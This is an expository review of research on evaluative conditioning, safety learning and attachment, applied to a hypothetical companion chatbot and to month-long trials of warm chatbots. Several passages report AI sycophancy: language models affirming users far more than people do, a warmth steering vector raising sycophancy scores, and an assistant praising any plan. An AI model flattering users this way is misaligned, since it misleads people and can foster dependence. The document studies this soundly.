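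In *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects*, Stahl, Bena and colleagues (2023) gave participants two sets of buttons, each marked "pleasant" and "unpleasant". If participants felt that they remembered what had appeared with an item, they used the upper set to report whether it was pleasant or unpleasant. If not, they used the lower set to say how they felt about the item. If conditioning persists after people forget the pairing, it should affect their answers on the lower set, but three experiments provided no support for this. An older method, which used only one set of buttons and separated memory from feeling statistically, had found a small effect, so the evidence is mixed.

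The same paper describes earlier experiments in which people's memories of pairings shifted towards what they already felt about the item, even when they believed they remembered clearly. Users' recollections of their conversations may therefore be unreliable. A user who has grown fond of Robin may sincerely remember it as kinder or more helpful than it was.

Gawronski and Corneille, who come from opposite sides of this debate, reviewed the evidence together in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects* (2024). They looked for proof that people can be unaware of an attitude, its cause, or its effect on their behaviour, and found strong evidence for all three "surprisingly scarce". This makes it unlikely that chatbots condition people on a large scale through pairings that nobody notices. The review is weaker evidence about users who notice the comfort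 but misjudge its influence on them, since few of the experiments above tested that.

### When the assistant causes the comfort

If people draw conclusions from pairings, the effect of a pairing should depend on how they think the two things are connected. Mattavelli, Rougier and Moran (2026), in *What Causes What*, tested this in two experiments with 680 people, who saw food brands paired with facial expressions. Some participants understood that the brand caused the expression, as when somebody smiles at a taste, while others understood that the expression was the cause. The pairings changed liking for the brands more when the brand was the cause.

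In the first experiment, this difference appeared only in what people said about the brands. In the second, the expressions stood for physical comfort or discomfort, and the difference also appeared on the Implicit Association Test. Kurdi, Morris and Cushman had studied a similar question in *Implicit Evaluations Reflect Causal Information*, in which 1,082 people watched a machine give out rewards. Some items set the machine off, while others were just present when it gave a reward. They concluded that even indirect measures of liking reflect what caused the reward.

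A link that reflected only co-occurrence should be equally strong regardless of the direction of causation, so these results favour the propositional account. They don't refute the dual-process account, because its defenders accept that beliefs about relations also change liking. The defenders would need to explain why the beliefs also affected an indirect measure, but they might be able to, because their model stores what people learn in both ways in a single network.

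Chat resembles the condition with the larger effect. The woman types out her fear, Robin answers, and she feels better. She has good reason to think that Robin caused the relief, but she would have no reason to credit a logo that was on the screen while a friend comforted her. Nobody in these experiments talked to a chatbot, so the size of the difference in chat is unknown. Still, the resemblance is another reason to suspect that studies in which pictures merely appear together on a screen underestimate the effect of an assistant.

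Users probably credit Robin more for some good feelings than for others. If Robin praises her essay, a user may attribute the pleasure to her own talent, but she is more likely to credit Robin if it talks her through a panic. The wording could matter too, because adding "I'm so glad I could help you through this" to the advice draws attention to Robin's part in her relief.

This makes it harder to say what would be wrong with conditioning a user. On the propositional account, conditioning her looks a lot like giving her reasons to like the assistant. If Robin does calm her down, her liking is based on a true belief. The problem arises when the reasons are bad, for instance when she likes Robin for praising her business plan but it would have praised any plan.

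### Are participants just giving the expected answer?

Some psychologists suspect that many of these experiments don't change liking, and that participants just give the ratings they think the experimenter wants, an effect called a demand artefact. Page (1969) suggested that noticing the pairings may be only a first step, and that people's ratings may change once they have worked out the experiment's purpose and decided to cooperate.

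Participants in conditioning studies may simply give the answers they think the experimenter wants. For a long time, researchers could reply that conditioning also worked on people who hadn't noticed the pairings and so couldn't have guessed what was expected. Corneille points out in *Recent evidence dismissing the role of demand characteristics in evaluative conditioning effects* that this reply is no longer convincing, because the evidence for unnoticed conditioning now looks so weak. This is awkward for the propositional account, because the more conditioning depends on awareness, the harder it is to distinguish from compliance with the experimenter.

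Nudler, Zvi and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Demand Characteristics Do Not Play a Dominant Role*, tested the objection directly. In three experiments, they told participants a hypothesis, which was sometimes the reverse of the usual effect (that items paired with pleasant things would become less likeable). If participants were just trying to please the experimenters, their ratings should have followed whichever hypothesis they heard, but the instructions hardly changed the effect. Corneille isn't persuaded, and describes the recent evidence against the demand explanation as ranging "from unimpressive to entirely nonsensical".

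Demand seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, because a participant who only wanted to please would have had no reason to ignore what the experimenter had just told her. It could still explain part of it, since some participants may not have believed the stated hypothesis or may have forgotten it before giving their ratings. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, also set out a framework for how the demands of an experiment can give rise to subjective experiences. If so, a participant might really feel the liking she thinks is expected of her, rather than just report it to be polite.

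If part of the laboratory effect comes from participants responding as they think the experimenter expects, that part may be missing when someone uses a chatbot alone, and half a standard deviation would be too high an estimate for a new user. But a company that advertises its app as a caring friend also tells people what they are supposed to feel. Chatbot trials have the same problem as the laboratory studies whenever participants can tell that they have the warm version and are then asked how warmly they feel towards it.

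### A user who knows the assistant is trained to please

Suppose the woman reads that Robin's developers trained it on users' ratings, and that it therefore tends to write what people like to hear. On the propositional account, this should change how she feels about Robin if she believes it and has it in mind at the relevant moment. If Robin would praise any business plan, its praise gives her little reason to like it. But Robin did bring her relief before the scan and help her sleep, whatever its developers intended, and she can reasonably like it for that even if she knows how it was trained.

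On the dual-process account, knowing about the training protects her less. People come to associate things that occur together even when they reject what the pairing seems to imply, so praise that she dismisses as flattery could still add to the warmth she feels when she sees the icon. She might tell a friend that Robin is a flatterer and still turn to it first at one in the morning. Changing her mind about the praise might not remove that warmth. Gawronski and Bodenhausen suggest that when many different pleasant things accompany an item, the item can become linked to the good feeling itself rather than to any one of them. Robin is kind in a different way every night, so her liking might not depend on any one compliment that she could later discount.

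The failure to find unnoticed conditioning doesn't show which account is right about her, because she noticed the praise. The remaining question is whether praise still affects her after she has noticed and rejected it. Researchers could test this by telling some users but not others how an assistant was trained, then comparing what both groups say about it and how they react to its icon. If the informed users rated the assistant lower but reacted just as warmly to the icon, that would support the dual-process account. It would also mean that explaining the training changes users' opinions more than their habits.

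## Can pairing make people like, want or feel attached to a partner?

Logos, cartoon characters and pictures of food are convenient conditioned stimuli, but people don't turn to them when frightened. An assistant such as Robin is more like a partner. Psychologists have studied, mostly separately, whether people come to like a partner who appears alongside good things, whether they come to feel safe with one who relieves their distress, and whether they can feel drawn to one they don't much enjoy. There is less evidence on each question than on the one before it, and less on all three for machines than for people.

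| Effect | With people | With machines |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Experiments that pair photographs of faces find a moderate effect | Praise and brief contact improve opinions of computers and robots, but the experiments don't isolate pairing |
| Security | Smiling faces seen after hidden threatening pictures become linked with words such as "comfort", which falls well short of a bond | People trust a reliable on-screen helper and call on it more, but the idea that a chatbot becomes a safety signal rests on analogy |
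| Wanting | An unreliable helper held people's attention even though they rated that helper worse | The idea that an icon acquires a pull of its own rests on analogy with addiction and gambling |

### Liking people who appear with good things

In the 1960s the psychologists Albert and Bernice Lott proposed that people come to like whoever is present when something good happens to them, even if that person didn't cause it. They had children play a game in groups of three, and the children who won prizes were later more likely to choose their fellow players as companions for an imagined trip. Donn Byrne and Gerald Clore extended the idea to what people say to each other. They argued that agreement is rewarding and that the good feeling attaches to the person who agrees. In Byrne's experiments, participants read a questionnaire supposedly filled in by a stranger, and the more answers matched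 their own, the more they liked the stranger.

On this account, users should very much like an assistant that agrees with everything. But a participant may also infer that someone who shares her views is sensible and would probably like her too, so these results don't show that the good feeling caused the liking.

*Guilty by Mere Association* (Walther, 2002) tested pairing without agreement or prizes. In the first of its five experiments, 40 students rated 90 photographs of men. For each student, a computer picked some faces the student felt neutral about and some the student liked a lot. It showed two neutral faces, Peter and Paul, one after the other, five times, and then showed Paul five times with a well-liked face. The students then preferred Paul to a control face. They also slightly preferred Peter to his control, although Peter had never appeared with a well-liked face. Across the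 five experiments, the effect on faces like Peter's averaged d = 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.63).

Walther also reversed the order. Paul first appeared with a liked or disliked face and then with a newcomer, who took on some of Paul's new value. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning. The Rescorla-Wagner rule implies that if Robin's developers added a voice after ten comforting sessions, the voice would gain almost nothing from the comfort itself, because the icon already predicts it. But the voice would appear with an icon the user likes, so it could gain value from the icon. A shopping service that the company put in the same window could gain value in the same way.

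Walther's experiments were small, with between 20 and 53 students in each. She used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the predicted direction, but several comparisons still fell just short of it. She also concluded that the effect didn't depend on awareness, because hardly anyone could describe the pairings afterwards. That conclusion has held up less well than the effect itself. She measured awareness with open questions after the experiment, which can miss people who were partly aware, as the rule in the surveillance task did.

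A partner also speaks, and what people say about others affects how they themselves are seen. Walther cites a 1998 study by Skowronski and colleagues, who found that speakers become associated with their own descriptions of other people, so that someone who calls a neighbour cruel comes to seem a little cruel. In 2008 Gawronski and Walther reported a related effect, in which people who express liking for others become more likeable and people who express dislike become less so. Their analysis suggested that participants were drawing a conclusion about the speaker, because the change in stated opinions could fully explain the change on indirect measures.

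Robin might therefore become more likeable without complimenting the user. Because it speaks generously of her sister, her doctor and the colleague she is complaining about, she may conclude that it is generous. However, the speakers in this research were people, and a user who thinks a chatbot has no opinion of her sister has less reason to conclude this.

### Praise from a computer

In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked with a computer on a cooperative task. The computer gave some of them apparently sincere praise, some of them flattery, and the rest generic feedback. People in the flattery group knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they were doing, much like a user who has learned that Robin would praise any business plan. Even so, they felt better than the generic-feedback group, thought they had performed better, and had a higher regard for the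 computer. Their responses were similar to those of people who received the sincere praise.

This suggests that knowing about Robin's training might not protect the user much. But each group had only about fourteen people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between sincere and insincere praise. When Johnson, Gardner and Wiles repeated the experiment in 2004 with 158 students, perhaps surprisingly, only those with a lot of computer experience responded to flattery in this way.

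The flattered participants were also in a better mood, which may have made them rate everything more kindly. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) describes a second experiment whose result is harder to explain by mood. People whose computer had helped them then gave more help to that computer than to a different one, whereas a good mood should have benefited both equally. The experiment also measured behaviour rather than self-reports. But returning a favour is a social habit, and people can do it for somebody they don't particularly like.

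Nass and others took such results to mean that people treat computers much as they treat one another. Shechtman and Horowitz challenged this in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, a study in which participants held a structured conversation by text. Those who thought they were talking to a person did more to build a relationship than those who thought they were talking to a program. An effect found between people may therefore be weaker with a chatbot, though today's assistants converse far better than the programs of that period.

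Research on current language models has found that people still like to hear that they are right. The models studied in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) affirmed users 49% more than people do on social questions, according to Fortune (2026). Among some 2,400 participants, 13% more said they were likely to use the sycophantic AI again than said so of the other version. These participants thought they had received good advice, which is a good reason to return that doesn't involve conditioning.

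Experiments with robots have the same limitation. In *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots* (Sarda Gou, Webb and Prescott, 2021), 20 people spent up to five minutes discussing shampoo with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Their average score on a five-point scale of negative attitudes to robots fell from 2.82 to 2.48 (d = 0.64), and a version of the Implicit Association Test showed a change of similar size. The stated attitudes of 20 people who met no robot didn't change. However, 77 of the study's 80 participants had never interacted with a humanoid robot, and many people get their ideas about robots from films, so five harmless minutes with Pepper may simply have corrected a false impression. The study also had no group who met a Pepper that was equally competent but not charming, so it can't show that pairing was responsible.

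### How relief could make Robin a source of safety

For the woman to become attached to Robin, it would have to make her feel safer. In *A learning theory of attachment*, Bosmans, Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues (2020) propose that children come to feel safer with their parents partly through safety learning. In a typical safety-learning experiment, an electric shock follows a tone unless a light comes on with it. The learner comes to fear the tone alone but not the tone and light together. The light then also reduces fear of anything else that has signalled the shock. In the theory, the parent has the same role as the light. A parent comforts a child who comes home upset after a quarrel at the playground. After many such episodes, the parent's presence is enough to calm her, even about a problem they haven't faced before.

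The Rescorla-Wagner rule can describe this if V now stands for how strongly the woman expects to feel terrible. Suppose the thought of the scan has a V of 1, Robin's icon starts at 0, and αβ is 0.2, as before. On the first night with Robin, the expected misery doesn't come, so λ is 0 and the icon's V changes by 0.2 × (0 − 1) = −0.2. If nights without Robin still go badly, the thought of the scan keeps its V of 1, and the icon's V reaches −0.36 after the second night with Robin and −0.89 after the tenth. The two then nearly cancel out, adding up to 0.11.

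If she had met Robin on a cheerful afternoon, she would have expected nothing bad. Total V would have been 0, and the icon's V would have changed by 0.2 × (0 − 0) = 0. However charming Robin was, the icon would have gained no strength as a safety signal, because she would have had no fear for it to remove.

This is one reason why comfort in distress may matter more than cheerfulness. Beckes and Coan (2015) give another in *The Distress-Relief Dynamic in Attachment Bonding*. They think that play, sex and familiarity can all help to form a bond, but that a person can only learn whether a partner will be there in trouble by being in trouble. A user might therefore like an assistant that tells jokes all day more than one that is steady when she is upset, but still not think of turning to it in a crisis. Other psychologists disagree, and think that steady warmth, acceptance and support for someone's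 independence can build security without any distress.

Attachment researchers resisted learning theories for decades. John Bowlby, who founded attachment theory, considered attachment an inborn system that could not be reduced to conditioning. Young animals and children form strong bonds even with caregivers who mistreat them, which is hard to explain if bonds come from reward. Studies of crying gave mixed results. If comfort reinforces crying, babies whose parents respond quickly should cry more over time. An influential 1972 study by Ainsworth and Bell found no such increase, but Hubbard and Van IJzendoorn found one in 1987 using better methods.

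Bosmans and colleagues try to accommodate both sides by accepting that the drive to form attachments is inborn and using learning to explain why some children come to trust their parents more than others do. They tentatively suggest that babies are biologically prepared to associate parents with safety after only a few experiences. This would explain why a baby becomes attached to the parent who soothes her and not to the chair they are sitting in. It also makes the theory harder to apply to chatbots, because a green icon might be more like the chair. But Robin answers in words, asks about the doctor and remembers the answer, so an adult may respond to it as she would to a person. The theory doesn't settle which comparison is better, and Bosmans and colleagues say it still lacks direct tests even for children and parents.

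### Smiling faces after a threat

The closest thing to a direct test in adults is a pair of experiments in *Of Snakes and Succor* (Beckes, Simpson and Erickson, 2010). In the first, 48 students looked at photographs of strangers with warm, genuine smiles. About a second before each face appeared, another picture flashed up for 14 milliseconds, and then a scrambled image covered it. The picture was a snake striking for half of the faces and a rolling pin for the other half. Each face appeared twenty times.

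The students then saw a face for half a second, followed by a string of letters, and pressed a key to say whether the letters made a word. People recognise a word faster when they have just seen something they associate with it. After seeing a face that had followed the snake, the students recognised words such as "comfort" and "protect" faster, and words such as "rejection" and "neglect" more slowly. The differences were at most a few hundredths of a second. Good and bad words unrelated to attachment, such as "awesome" and "corrupt", showed no such pattern.

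Ordinary evaluative conditioning would have made the faces paired with the snake less likeable, because they appeared with something unpleasant, just as Robin's icon appears with dread. Instead, the faces became associated with relief, presumably because they smiled and the threat came first. The second experiment, with 90 students, replaced the snake with a photograph of a badly injured body and showed some students faces with blank expressions. The same pattern appeared, but only for smiling faces.

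The design is clever, but the results are fragile. The main effects had p-values of 0.034 and 0.043, close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05. When Beckes and colleagues analysed only the smiling faces in the second experiment, the effect was no longer significant. The students also reported no awareness of the snake or the injury, and the larger and more careful studies of conditioning without awareness have mostly found no effect. A chatbot user is aware of her fear, so the effect might be stronger in chat, but we can't infer that from these data.

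The participants in the experiments did not become attached to the photographs either. Beckes and Coan, one of whom ran the experiments, say that such associations are not a bond. They regard distress at separation as the best evidence of a bond, because adults seek out other people's company for many reasons besides attachment. In their view, a bond exists when someone's body has come to rely on another person to keep stress under control, so that losing that person disrupts sleep, hormones and mood.

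Coan and others studied an established bond by scanning married women's brains while threatening them with an electric shock. The brain's response to the threat was weaker when the women held a stranger's hand than when they were alone, and weaker still when they held their husband's, especially in the happiest marriages. Conditioning could have produced this difference through years of finding relief with the husband, but a happy marriage involves so much else that the scans can't show that it did.

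There is one experiment with an on-screen helper. In *Trust development as an expectancy-learning process*, Bosmans, Waters and colleagues (2019) had thirty adults play a game in which they fed a hungry donkey by choosing among four doors. One door hid five green apples, another hid one green apple, a third hid one red apple and the last hid five red apples. Green apples raised the score and red ones lowered it. For ten rounds an animated figure, which the researchers call a caregiver, recommended a door. Its advice was always right for some participants, right 70% of the time for others, and right half the time for the rest. In the next twenty rounds, participants got its advice only if they pressed a button.

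| Advice in the first ten rounds | Average trust afterwards | Average calls for help in twenty later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 9.6 | 17.5 |
| Right 70% of the time | 5.5 | 14.2 |
| Right half the time | 2.9 | 8.4 |

The figure's advice was always right in the later rounds, but the participants didn't know this. Those who had started with the half-reliable version still called it less than half the time, and their trust didn't recover by a statistically significant amount. First impressions of an assistant may be similarly hard to repair. But learning that a source of advice is accurate, as the participants did, is ordinary and sensible. They had lost some apples in a game but hadn't been frightened, so the experiment doesn't show whether the figure would have calmed them if they had been.

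### Feeling drawn to something without enjoying it more

Someone can be drawn to an assistant without finding it especially pleasant or safe. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge call the pull of a cue its incentive salience. Wanting and enjoying can diverge because they depend on partly separate brain systems. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in certain brain regions stop seeking food, but they still lick their lips as usual when someone puts sugar in their mouths. By contrast, Robinson and Berridge think that in addiction, repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive, so the sight of a syringe sets off a stronger craving even if the drug gives no more pleasure than before.

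If Robin's icon acquired this kind of pull, the woman might open the app while waiting for a kettle to boil, without deciding to or expecting to enjoy it. Her ratings of Robin could stay the same or fall. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern, though it has other possible explanations. The theory was also based on research into drugs that act directly on the dopamine system. Kind words affect that system only through ordinary experience, and most ordinary pleasures don't turn into cravings.

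Relief may be better than pleasure at creating this kind of seeking. *Addiction spectrum disorder*, a theoretical paper from 2026, argues that escape from an unpleasant state may reinforce behaviour at least as strongly as a pleasant reward does. One reason it gives is that a person who acts to end something unpleasant is still feeling it when they act, whereas a pleasant reward often comes some time after the action. The paper also suggests that people who first use a drug for enjoyment come to use it only to escape how they feel without it. The timing is similar when the woman writes to Robin at night, because she writes while the dread is at its worst and it eases within a minute or two.

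An important difference, however, is that drugs often cause the misery they relieve, because withdrawal sets in as they wear off. Robin doesn't cause the scan she dreads, and once the results come back clear, she may have no more reason to write at one in the morning. For the cycle to sustain itself, using Robin would have to keep causing her distress. That might happen if she stopped calling friends and became lonelier, or never learned that the dread passes by itself. Either could make her emotionally dependent on Robin without any craving.

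### Is a chatbot like a slot machine?

Critics often compare apps to slot machines, which pay out on a variable-ratio schedule, meaning that any pull might bring a reward but nobody can predict which one will. B. F. Skinner and his successors found that animals on such a schedule respond at high rates and carry on long after the rewards have stopped. Stopping is hard because a player can infer little from a losing streak. If a machine pays out one time in ten, she has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of losing any given twenty pulls in a row, even when the machine is working normally. If it had paid out every time, she could infer from a single loss that something had changed.

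People don't always respond to rewards as Skinner's pigeons did, because they talk to themselves about what the rule might be. In three experiments, Reed (2020) found that people behaved more like the pigeons when a second task kept them busy. They also responded faster on medium-sized ratios of responses to rewards than on small or large ones, so making a reward rarer doesn't always make people work harder for it. Someone who chats to an assistant while half-watching television may be more like Reed's busy participants than someone who gives the conversation full attention.

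The slot-machine comparison fits warmth poorly because Robin is kind every time. Skinner's findings suggest that a user rewarded this regularly would give up fairly quickly if the kindness stopped, and she may often have had enough after one conversation. Constant kindness could still bring her back every night, just as people keep buying a painkiller that always works. But critics who blame unpredictability would then be wrong about the cause, which would be reliable relief.

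Human partners are less regular, and *Desperately Seeking Support* tested the effect of unpredictable help. Participants saw a signal that an electric shock was coming and pressed a button to ask for help from someone supposedly in another room. Some helpers always responded, while others responded on a variable-ratio schedule, meaning after a varying number of requests. Measurements of brain electrical activity showed that the unreliable helpers attracted more attention, and participants associated them more strongly with positive attachment words in a reaction-time test. But when asked directly, participants rated the unreliable helpers more negatively. This is close to wanting without liking, and it is the best evidence that unpredictability can increase attraction to a partner, though it doesn't show that people would choose to stay with one who was unreliable.

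The donkey game is weak evidence to the contrary. People called the half-reliable figure least, but they had little reason to call it. Following its advice brought five green apples half the time and five red ones the other half, for an average gain of zero, the same as choosing doors at random. The game also never withdrew the rewards, so it couldn't test whether unpredictable help is harder to give up.

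Several things in a chat vary even when the tone doesn't. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a dull answer one day and a perceptive one the next. Many apps have a button that replaces a reply with a new one, which is probably the closest thing in a chatbot to a lever that sometimes delivers a reward. Relief varies too, since the same kind words may settle a user one night and do nothing the next. Someone who asks for a fifteenth version of a poem, or keeps rewording a question in the hope of a better answer, looks a little like a gambler. But this happens within a single sitting and the reward is a good poem or answer, so it doesn't imply that the person feels anything for the assistant.

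Robin's warmth can become unpredictable by accident. A company might release an update that makes Robin cooler, then reverse it after complaints. Or a safety feature might sometimes classify the woman's frightened message as a sign of crisis and reply with a standard paragraph and a telephone number, but let Robin comfort her as usual on other nights. To her, Robin would seem to respond to distress only some of the time. *Desperately Seeking Support* suggests that she would think less of Robin and watch it more closely. This is a guess, because the experiment involved a supposed human helper and a threatened shock, but a developer could check it by comparing how often people return after consistent and inconsistent responses to similar messages.

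## What happens when people talk with a warm AI for weeks?

Several research groups have had people talk to a chatbot regularly for between five days and five weeks, which tests the effects of repeated conversation more directly than experiments with pictures, games or single encounters. In the largest trial, a friendlier AI left people somewhat sadder when the conversations ended, although they enjoyed talking to it less as the weeks went by. The trials that measured dependence found no clear sign that the chatbot caused it, and no trial isolated the effect of pairing.

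### Setting the warmth of a model

The largest trial is the one by Kirk and colleagues, who needed an AI whose friendliness they could turn up and down in small steps. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that Meta lets anyone download and modify. As such a model processes a conversation, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add at one of these layers. If the model's numbers at that layer are h and the steering vector is v, the model continues from

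h + m × v

instead of from h, where m is a multiplier that the researchers choose.

To find v, Kirk and colleagues used almost 16,000 training examples, each with one reply meant to build a relationship and one meant to avoid doing so. They adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-building replies more likely and subtracting it made the others more likely. In the trial, m was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The model behaves as usual at 0 and is cold and formal at −1. At 1, it jokes, describes feelings, claims to have had experiences and expresses personal interest in the user.

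Users can talk a model out of written instructions to be friendly, so the researchers steered the model instead, though instructions would have been simpler. When they simulated users who asked for a different manner, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model hardly changed. In a preliminary study, 297 people found that the model seemed steadily warmer as m rose and stayed about as coherent.

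The vector also raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy, from 37% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trial used a slightly narrower range of multipliers, but its warmer versions probably still agreed with people more, so it can't show whether friendliness or agreement caused its results.

### Four weeks of conversations

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults whose ages, genders and ethnic groups matched the census, and randomly assigned them to the five versions. Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their own health, careers and relationships, and half debated UK policy. For half of the participants, the AI remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started finished, and dropout rates did not differ between versions. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions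 about a month later.

Participants rated the AI from 0 to 100 after every conversation, and on Fridays they answered questions about attachment, also from 0 to 100. The table compares the two warm versions (0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1).

| Measure | What participants rated | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| Likeability | How much they liked it | +5.4 |
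| Helpfulness | How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Perceived understanding | Whether they felt connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Separation distress | Whether they were sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Reliance | Whether they wished to discuss problems with it between sessions, and had used its advice | +2.7 |
| Self-disclosure | Whether they were comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
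| Future companionship | How likely they were to seek companionship from AI | +5.8 |

Most of these differences are modest. People who later chose to say goodbye to the AI scored about 30 points higher on separation distress than people who didn't, which is about five times the effect of warmth.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so about half of the change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time. Ratings of helpfulness didn't show this pattern.

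By contrast, separation distress, or how sad people were to stop talking to the AI, rose by about 2 points a week in every version, and slightly faster in the warm ones. Perceived understanding, or how well people felt the AI understood them, fell by 1.7 points a week, and also fell faster in the warm versions.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth multiplier of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel with robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama with a multiplier of 0.28. Ordinary assistants were therefore already fairly close to the level with the largest effects.

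What people talked about sometimes mattered more than the AI's manner. Those who discussed their own lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. The gap may partly reflect the questions used to measure reliance, because people are more likely to act on advice about their jobs than on an argument about taxes. Giving the AI memory made little difference to most outcomes, and warm versions seemed to users to remember more even when they had no memory.

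At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye and leaving at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, but 44% did it. This choice is a useful check on the questionnaires because it measures behaviour, but it is hard to interpret. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm versions but also frequent with the coldest one, so warm and cold versions did not clearly differ overall. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 4% for the others. Some of them may have said goodbye out of curiosity about how it would respond, or out of politeness.

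Four weeks of warmth had no measurable benefit for mental or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health, which combined well-being, depression and anxiety, was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.05 standard deviations. Warm versions did improve people's mood straight after a conversation, by about 2.5 points, but this benefit also shrank. People who discussed their own lives had very slightly worse emotional health at the end than those who debated policy. Compared with the group who had only one session, the policy debaters had improved and those who discussed their own lives had stayed about the same, so personal conversations may have replaced something better without doing harm themselves.

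### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results as a separation of wanting from liking, as described in theories of addiction. That interpretation depends heavily on their measure of separation distress, a single question about whether people were sad that the week's conversations were over. People can be sad that something has ended without feeling a pull to start again. Reported sadness also rose mainly in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good. On the last Friday, participants could have been sad about losing the AI, the daily routine or the pay, and 93% of participants had enjoyed the study.

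None of this explains the difference between warm and cold versions, because everyone lost the same routine and pay. The 6-point effect is therefore more convincing than the rise over the month. The evidence that distress rose faster with warm versions is weaker (p = 0.045), and much of the gap seems to have existed by the first Friday.

The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking for the AI and their separation distress had risen or fallen. They reported that 23% came to like the AI less but became sadder about stopping, and called this a sign of "dependency formation". But the sorting put every participant into one of four groups regardless of the size of the changes, so someone whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point would be in the 23%. With only four weekly measurements of sadness, many small trends must be noise.

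Liking fell for about 41% of people and distress rose for about 68%. If the two changes were unrelated, we would expect about 28% of people (0.41 × 0.68) to show both.

| Liking of the AI | Separation distress | Share observed | Share expected if the trends were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% | 40% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% | 13% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% | 19% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% | 28% |

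The supposedly dependent group was smaller than this calculation predicts. In general, people who came to like the AI more also became sadder to stop talking to it, as one would expect if wanting and liking normally go together. The 23% is therefore not an estimate of how many users are becoming dependent.

The differences between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence, because noise should affect all the groups equally. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed both falling liking and rising distress. Comparing warm, personal conversations with cold, political ones, it was about one more for every 11 people. These figures still partly overlap with what the averages show, since liking fell and distress rose in the warm groups.

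The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye after one session. But people chose which study to join, and those willing to talk to an AI every weekday may have liked AI more to begin with. Warmth increased people's interest in future AI companionship after four weeks but not after a single session. Repetition may not explain this difference, because the single-session group answered a month after their only conversation, while the others answered on the day of their last one. A single warm conversation may have had an effect that wore off.

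### How well does conditioning explain the results?

Some of the results are what we would expect from conditioning. People came to like an AI more when it was friendly while helping them, and they were sadder to lose it. The friendly and unfriendly versions did not differ in helpfulness, so it is unlikely that people just found the friendly ones more useful. The split between wanting and liking, so far as it is real, also fits the theory of incentive salience.

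The timing of the warm AI's advantage doesn't fit conditioning well. If liking builds up through repeated pairing and levels off after about twenty pairings, the advantage should start small, grow over the first few days and then hold steady. Instead, it was largest after the first conversation and then declined. A conversation contains several friendly replies, so some conditioning could have happened before anyone gave a rating, but this doesn't explain the decline. Some laboratory studies found that repeated rating can weaken a conditioned preference, yet people rated the cold versions just as often and came to like them more. That increase may just be due to familiarity, which can occur without any pleasant pairing.

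Conditioning might still have occurred. People were rating the conversation they had just had, so their answers reflected both the value of the AI itself (the conditioned stimulus) and their enjoyment of its jokes and kind words (the unconditioned stimulus). Jokes become less enjoyable by the twentieth day. The AI's name could have become more appealing while its conversation became less so, but Kirk and colleagues didn't measure reactions to a name or icon on its own. The AI may also have lost some of its acquired appeal because people no longer enjoyed its kindness as much. These explanations make the theory compatible with the results, but if it allows liking to rise or fall, neither outcome supports it much.

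Strong warmth raises a similar problem. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts more learning from a more intense outcome, so the warmest AI should have produced the most attachment, but it did not. The obvious explanation is that people find extreme friendliness from a machine unpleasant, so it isn't a stronger reward. If so, a reply's warmth is a poor guide to how much pleasure it gives, and a company that kept adding warmth would eventually reduce attachment.

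The design can't show whether conditioning caused the attachment, because the researchers varied the AI's whole manner. The warm versions moved people 14 points along a scale from "tool" to "friend", so people may have concluded that a friendly AI was more like a friend. They could then be sad to lose it without any conditioning. The study also had no control group that used a neutral AI and received equally kind words separately.

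### A month with ChatGPT

A second large trial, by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, measured emotional dependence itself (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or a free choice of topic. Neither the text or voice format nor the topic assignment had a significant effect on people's loneliness, social life, emotional dependence or problematic use.

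In an earlier analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (March 2025) reported that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after adjusting for how long each person had used ChatGPT. But the version of ChatGPT might change how long people use it, so adjusting for time spent can undo the benefit of random assignment. The later finding of no effect is therefore safer to rely on.

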